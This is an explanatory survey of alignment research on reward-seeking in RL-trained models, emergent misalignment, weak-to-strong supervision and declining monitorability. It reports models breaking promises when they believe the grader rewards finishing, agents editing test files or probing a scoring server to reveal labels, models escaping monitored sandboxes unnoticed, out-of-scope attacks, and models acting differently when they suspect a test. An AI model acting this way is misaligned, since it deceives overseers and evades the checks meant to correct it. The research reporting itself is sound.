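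The equation explains changes after they happen but can't predict how a training run will go. It also requires a score for the trait, which is easy to define for agreeing with suggestions but very hard to define for wanting power. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. That could work for overconfidence, but a penalty for a hidden aim would apply only to the signs that the scorer can detect.

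Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the related question of which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures. The team tested it on several RL pipelines and models, and hopes developers can use it to remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms.

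### What o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

A model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points in an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

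Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. In one example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. The documents described various parties' preferences but never showed an AI system acting on them, so the models had no such behavior to copy.

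Even a successful change of belief can mislead. If a model learns that graders like list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and starts writing them, it may have concluded that users like them too. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader one preference and another party the opposite one, and a second copy of the model trained on the reverse. Let $a$ be how often the model uses list comprehensions when it believes that the grader wants them and the other party doesn't, and $b$ how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

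$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The first tests used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties other than the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Each combination needed its own fine-tuned model, so there were 36 for each of the four checkpoints. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during RL. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed little during RL, so RL had not just made the model more responsive to whatever it read about people's preferences.

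The more worrying test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

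| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the earlier checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one hand-picked transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader ran unit tests, the model made the promise and broke it.

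The late model's 87 percent rate of dishonesty was close to its rate before the researchers gave it any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the rate fell to 9 percent. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to honesty. The late model was highly correctable in that changing its belief about rewards greatly changed its behavior. But its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is poor protection when the grader is wrong or absent.

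### How far the o3 result can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, possibly because the original model already tended to and the training had not fully changed that.

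They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing their unit test files. The average shift toward the grader's preference on list comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had not learned to cheat as thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so learning to edit test files appears to have made these models more inclined to satisfy graders in general.

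Other observations support this. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about oversight as capabilities-focused RL went on. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward. That is some evidence for the assumption in *Physics of RL* that attending to the grader helps a model earn reward.

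The main result comes from only one training run. Most of the tasks were short, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and more capable models may one day detect implanted beliefs.

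*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This could mean that Olmo's training did not encourage reward-seeking, which would be good evidence that RL doesn't always do so. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the documents had failed to take effect. The two studies leave it uncertain how common the effect is.

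The method also doesn't reveal why a model follows its grader. Approval might be the model's end in itself, or a way to avoid modification so that it can pursue another aim later. The o3 results are therefore evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking in a broad sense that includes scheming, but they don't show that RL produced a schemer.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might learn only that, or it might start behaving badly in general. Concern about the second possibility grew in 2025, when Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model went on to recommend theft as a way to make money and to name Hitler as its favorite historical figure. Evans and his colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

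That experiment used supervised training, so it is hard to argue that demonstrations are always the safer way to shape a model's aims. An ordinary model can pick up a whole character from a narrow set of bad demonstrations, and a perfect schemer can copy good ones without changing its aim. Supervised training can therefore strongly affect a model's apparent motives without giving developers much control over which motives it acquires.

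MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that RL could have a similar effect. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on real environments Anthropic used for RL. When the model learned to cheat there, it could also become egregiously misaligned in other ways. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment is better evidence of what can follow once a model starts cheating than of how often ordinary training leads a model to cheat.

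Later results have been weaker. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a partial replication with open models, including an Olmo model with seven billion parameters. Some runs produced wider misconduct. The worst examples came from models that had read about the cheats in their prompts, but some models that had learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall.

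In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find, according to Astral Codex Ten. It cheated inventively on benchmarks, but behaved no worse than the regular model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, it would do such things if the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

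This is reassuring about ordinary conversations but less so about work, because much of what companies want from AI agents comes with tests, scores and monitors. A model might also mistake other situations for graded ones. In both the exception and the o3 result, the model's behavior depended on whether it saw a grader to satisfy.

These experiments may have had different results because the models interpreted their cheating differently. Evans and colleagues found that a model could learn to write insecure code without broader effects if the user wanted it for a cybersecurity class. Hacker Opus may similarly have treated cheating as part of the exercise, and so had no reason to see itself as a villain. Developers can encourage this interpretation with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the behavior is acceptable there. MacDiarmid and colleagues, among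 others, found that this helped, although Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still behaved badly in some contexts.

The writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, which Astral Codex Ten also describes. Quick habits, such as an irritating writing style, may carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans appear only where they serve a goal. Hacking another company's servers might help a model on a benchmark, but it rarely helps a user who wants advice about a spreadsheet. If this is right, ordinary use provides little evidence about how the model would behave if its goal conflicted with the rules.

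### Rewarding good traits

RL can also favor good conduct if developers reward it. The strongest evidence comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In some, a model had to admit uncertainty about a scientific conclusion instead of overstating it. The researchers made these conversations a small share of an otherwise standard set of RL data, then compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL.

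The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, honesty, reward hacking and harmful advice, among other things. By chance alone, it would do better on about half. The count doesn't show how large each improvement was, and the evaluations overlap in what they measure. But many came from other researchers and used different tasks and graders from those in training.

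The improvements also carried over between fields. When the researchers left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations based on criteria written by physicians. When they trained only on health conversations, it improved on unrelated tests of reward hacking and deception. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, because good behavior spread from one area to others.

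The good behavior was also hard to undo. Prompts telling the model to adopt a harmful persona affected it less than they affected the comparison model, while prompts asking for more helpful health advice worked equally well on both. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model that had been through the beneficial training got somewhat worse at health questions but mostly kept its good conduct elsewhere, while the comparison model got much worse in both areas. However, the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might account for part of the difference.

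The strongest case for RL is that the same tendency that spreads cheating can also spread honesty, and that developers need only a small amount of suitable data to use it. On this view, RL's strong effect on a model's aims is an advantage if developers reward the right things. The results are also evidence against the idea that rewards teach only narrow tricks.

### Good character or a better guess about the grader

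A reward-seeker could also have scored well on those evaluations. It might have learned from the training conversations that graders favor honesty and caution, and then acted honestly and cautiously wherever it detected a possible test. This would explain why the improvement spread from health to deception, since predicting what graders favor is useful in every field. It could also explain the resistance to harmful personas, if the model predicted that the grader would favor resistance.

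Højmark and colleagues worry about alignment training in general for this reason. When developers punish a reward-seeking model for misconduct, the model may learn only that this kind of misconduct loses reward. They cite earlier work that trained models not to scheme. That training carried over to new situations significantly less well when models were more aware of their graders.

The reward-seeking explanation isn't obviously the better one. It requires the model to recognize very different evaluations as tests and guess correctly what each rewards, while general honesty would explain the same results more simply. Reward-seeking also makes resistance to harmful fine-tuning harder to explain, because a model that cared only about reward would have no particular reason to keep behaving well in other areas while training rewarded it for giving bad medical advice.

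The method used on o3 could help settle this question. Researchers could take the model trained on beneficial traits and the comparison model, and teach some copies of each that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while developers and users want honesty. They could teach other copies the reverse. If beneficial training had made honesty part of the model's character, its behavior should differ much less between the two beliefs than the comparison model's does. If the training had only taught it what graders like, new beliefs about graders should undo much of the improvement.

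In a second test, researchers could suppress the model's internal representation of graders, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and check whether honesty declines along with reward. In a third, they could give the model long tasks with no sign of grading, then have people look for dishonesty. Fine-tuning both models on bad medical advice after equal amounts of RL would show how much of the resistance came from the beneficial conversations.

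Any of these tests would need a comparison with a known reward-seeker. If the invented documents also failed to change the behavior of Redwood's cheating models, a steady rate of honesty in the beneficial model would not be evidence about its aims.

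## Whether the weakest correction and the greatest danger arrive together

A model that behaves well only to satisfy its grader is most dangerous where no grader can tell good work from bad. Models may reach that point at about the time they become able to do great harm, depending on which abilities they gain first and whether overseers keep up.

### Where models pass people first

Models don't surpass people at everything at once. They have settled mathematical conjectures that no one had been able to settle, but a proof checker still provides a reliable reward in mathematics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is this easy to verify and on open-ended tasks.

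Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public, along with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested sensible hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

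The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, but bias is unlikely to explain results this poor. Two papers are a small sample, though, and developers have released stronger models since.

Combining the two distinctions gives four situations:

| | A machine can check the result | No machine can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| People still do the task better | Demonstrations and outcome rewards both work | Demonstrations work, and human ratings mostly do |
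| Models do the task better | Outcome rewards work | Neither works reliably |

The argument about weak correction applies when models do better than people at tasks no machine can check. The research agents had not reached that stage, since human experts could see what was wrong with the agents' work and had done better themselves. Developers could still correct such agents with demonstrations, although each demonstration of a months-long project would be expensive.

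### Which skills make scheming dangerous

Breaking into computers is a dangerous skill that is easy to check. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models completed the hardest cyberattack test that the UK's AISI had designed, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, while building and securing the test had taken five months. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. AISI still regards the result as a lower limit on what the models can do.

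Outcome rewards can probably train hacking far beyond the human level, because it is obvious whether a break-in succeeded. But even rewards that always measure success correctly can do nothing to stop a model from breaking into systems without being asked. Developers who trained a superhuman hacker this way would still need another way to judge its conduct.

Other skills a schemer needs are more like open-ended research. A schemer might have to mislead people for months, sabotage a project unnoticed, or judge when a bid for power would succeed. Feedback on such attempts is slow and ambiguous, and the schemer may get only one chance. The research agents had weaknesses that would also spoil a long scheme. They misjudged how much time they had, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and persisted with approaches that weren't working.

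If the skills needed for scheming continue to lag, models will be dangerous hackers before they are competent schemers. Developers might then catch early schemes and learn from them, but even a clumsy scheme by a superhuman hacker could do enormous damage.

### Aligning one slightly stronger model at a time

Overseers may also be able to keep up. Some AI safety writers argue that instead of aligning a vastly superhuman model directly, humans need only produce a trustworthy model about as good as they are at research, perhaps one that can carry out a year-long project. That model would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next. The work gets harder to evaluate at each step, but more AI labor is available to evaluate it, so the gap between overseer and model would never become very large.

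Critics reply that errors would accumulate. If alignment survives each step with probability $p$, it survives $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, the probability is 82 percent after 10 steps and 49 percent after 35. This calculation assumes that no generation repairs a fault it inherited. An honest model might well repair one, whereas a scheming model would try to pass its aims on.

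The critics also doubt that lessons from one level of ability carry over to the next. Learning to stop a model from inventing facts, for instance, may not help much with stopping it from flattering people. They also point out that the first model in the chain has to be aligned, not just too weak to do harm. Supporters agree, and for them the main question is whether models of roughly human ability will scheme.

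### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI found a way to test a single step of such a chain. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human overseer. They first trained the small model on correct answers, then used its predictions, mistakes included, to fine-tune a much larger model. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. If $a_w$ is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, $a_{ws}$ that of the student it trained, and $a_s$ that of the student trained on correct answers, the share of the gap that the student recovers is

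$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{ws} - a_w}{a_s - a_w}$$

where PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". For example, if the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, its student 75 percent and the student trained on correct answers 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions about topics such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers even when they differed from the supervisor's. When student and supervisor differed most in size, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. But when the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered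 only about 10 percent of the gap. This is discouraging for human oversight, because RL from human feedback depends on models that make this kind of prediction.

The experiments included a small version of the chain of successors, in which a weak model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one, and so on. In chess puzzles, this worked much better than having the weakest model train the strongest directly. It helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

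These results are compatible with the premise that supervised targets are only as good as their source, because training stopped before the students had fully learned their targets. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student would copy its supervisor perfectly and the PGR would be zero. In practice, the accuracy of students with much weaker supervisors often rose at first and then fell as the students learned the supervisors' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model for too long.

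A student can surpass its supervisor only if training does not force it to match all of the supervisor's answers. That freedom is useful when the student would use it to do the task well. But a scheming model could use it to underperform on purpose, and a supervisor too weak to recognize the best answer wouldn't notice.

Burns and colleagues mention two other reasons why the real problem may be harder. Future models will have learned a great deal about how people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work, while superhuman models will have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

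### Automated research on weak supervision

Anthropic recently set AI agents to work on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a four-billion-parameter model using only a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

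One of their methods, which reached 0.93, searches the strong model, without labels, for a pattern of activity that separates right answers from wrong ones. It then gives most weight to the training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak supervisor. Like the added term in the 2023 experiments, the method relies on information already in the strong model.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on new datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could easily have been chance.

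The agents also had help that overseers of superhuman models may not have. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct labels and returned a PGR score. They therefore found their methods by searching for a good outcome on a task with known answers. Some also cheated by changing their answer to a single question and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted the agents' cheats, but they detected and disqualified them.

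Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could train models to judge "fuzzier" work that has no such score. So far, its automated research has focused on results it can measure. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and flattery, but acknowledged that the success of alignment research is extremely difficult to measure.

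### Research that nobody can easily check

A 2025 essay by Carlsmith explains why this difficulty could affect the timing. Some research only has to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers can run experiments or check proofs. Conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and forecasting, can't be tested in either way. People have to evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement this way.

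Research that makes models more capable often only has to improve a metric. Much alignment research is normal experimental science, but some is conceptual, such as deciding whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. AI may therefore speed up gains in ability before it can do all the work needed to control them. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

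There are two reasons to think this could happen in time. Carlsmith expects that a model able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. So somebody would probably have a model with the necessary skill before any disaster, and the problem would be getting it to use that skill safely. Difficulties with evaluation also slow other kinds of automation, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them.

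Scheming weakens both reasons for hope. A scheming model could do excellent work in other fields and poor work on alignment, so its success elsewhere would be less reassuring. Evaluators would also need higher standards, because they would have to detect deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes. Even if they could tell good research from bad, the model might withhold its best ideas.

AI assistants can help people evaluate such work, but only up to a point. For example, Carlsmith doubts that they could enable ordinary online crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. Process-based RL would have the same difficulty because it depends on the same judgments.

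### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Overseers don't always need to evaluate a model's work if they can see that it is misbehaving. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One important source is the reasoning that models write down before they act. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, AISI warned that oversight was likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December it had begun to erode, in some respects faster than they had expected.

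One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The models AISI had tested before could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes or less.

Models can also better control the reasoning they do write. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described a study in March 2026 in which 13 models were told to change their reasoning in specified ways, such as by avoiding certain words. The best succeeded only about 15 percent of the time. For moderately long reasoning, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives later OpenAI figures of 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that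 models still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Its tests measured only what models could do when told to, not how often they hide their reasoning unprompted.

AISI also told models to try to escape simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest of these environments, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

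Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. This is a problem for the idea that each generation can oversee the next, though in other tests reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

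### Why reinforcement learning is only part of the cause

Correction and oversight may not weaken together for the same reason, because models can become harder to monitor without RL. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that the ability to reason without writing improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text. Some changes in network design improve it too. A developer who gave up RL completely could therefore still get a model that is good at hidden reasoning.

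RL does contribute, because it can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. But training on text from other models, one of the main alternatives to outcome rewards, can have the same effect. OpenAI cautions that both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, though it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### Better behavior and more suspicion of tests

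Over the same period, the newest models have generally behaved better in tests of misconduct. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes results that Anthropic reported in November 2026. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test of reward hacking by the company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, while several other companies' models cheated more than 10 percent of the time.

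Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work. But in AISI's simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clearer instructions about what was off limits substantially reduced these attacks.

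It is also becoming harder to tell how far good test results apply to ordinary use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. 凤凰网 reports that it considered the possibility in 96 percent of runs of one AISI test. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models voiced such suspicions in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real coding sessions.

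Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of tests and 15 percent of real sessions, testers will measure a misconduct rate of 2 percent, while the rate in real use will be 8.5 percent. Real models may behave just as well when they suspect nothing, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. But in the o3 study, beliefs about the grader greatly changed how often a model broke its promises, so developers have reason to take seriously the possibility that suspicion changes behavior. If suspicion becomes more common in tests, measured misconduct could fall even if the model's conduct in ordinary use stayed the same.

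### Hidden reasoning and the timing of scheming

Some researchers think that the risk of scheming depends less on how much RL a model has had than on how well it can plan in reasoning that people can't read. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, writes that he considers a model much more likely to scheme if it is good at general reasoning of this kind, including careful thought about complex plans. He would also become much more worried if developers adopted designs that let models reason at length in internal numbers instead of words. He now thinks this is less likely to happen before AI can fully automate AI research, because ordinary language models have progressed so quickly without it.

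*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the chance of scheming at about 15 percent for the first models able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from perhaps 25 percent. It argues that models start from human writing, in which short trains of thought are mostly benign. RL could overcome this only by rewarding the kinds of misconduct that favor schemers, and the reward hacking seen so far mostly does not favor them. According to the essay, this reasoning applies partly to models whose written thoughts no longer matter much, but hardly at all to vastly superhuman ones.

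Greenblatt roughly guesses that about a third of the risk comes from models that scheme before AI has made human researchers obsolete, and two-thirds from later models. Most of the danger would then come when humans can largely no longer provide demonstrations, as the argument predicts. But in the earlier period, people could still demonstrate much of the work, and a scheming model could copy the demonstrations. Developers would have to catch it through monitoring and tests, which are already becoming less reliable.
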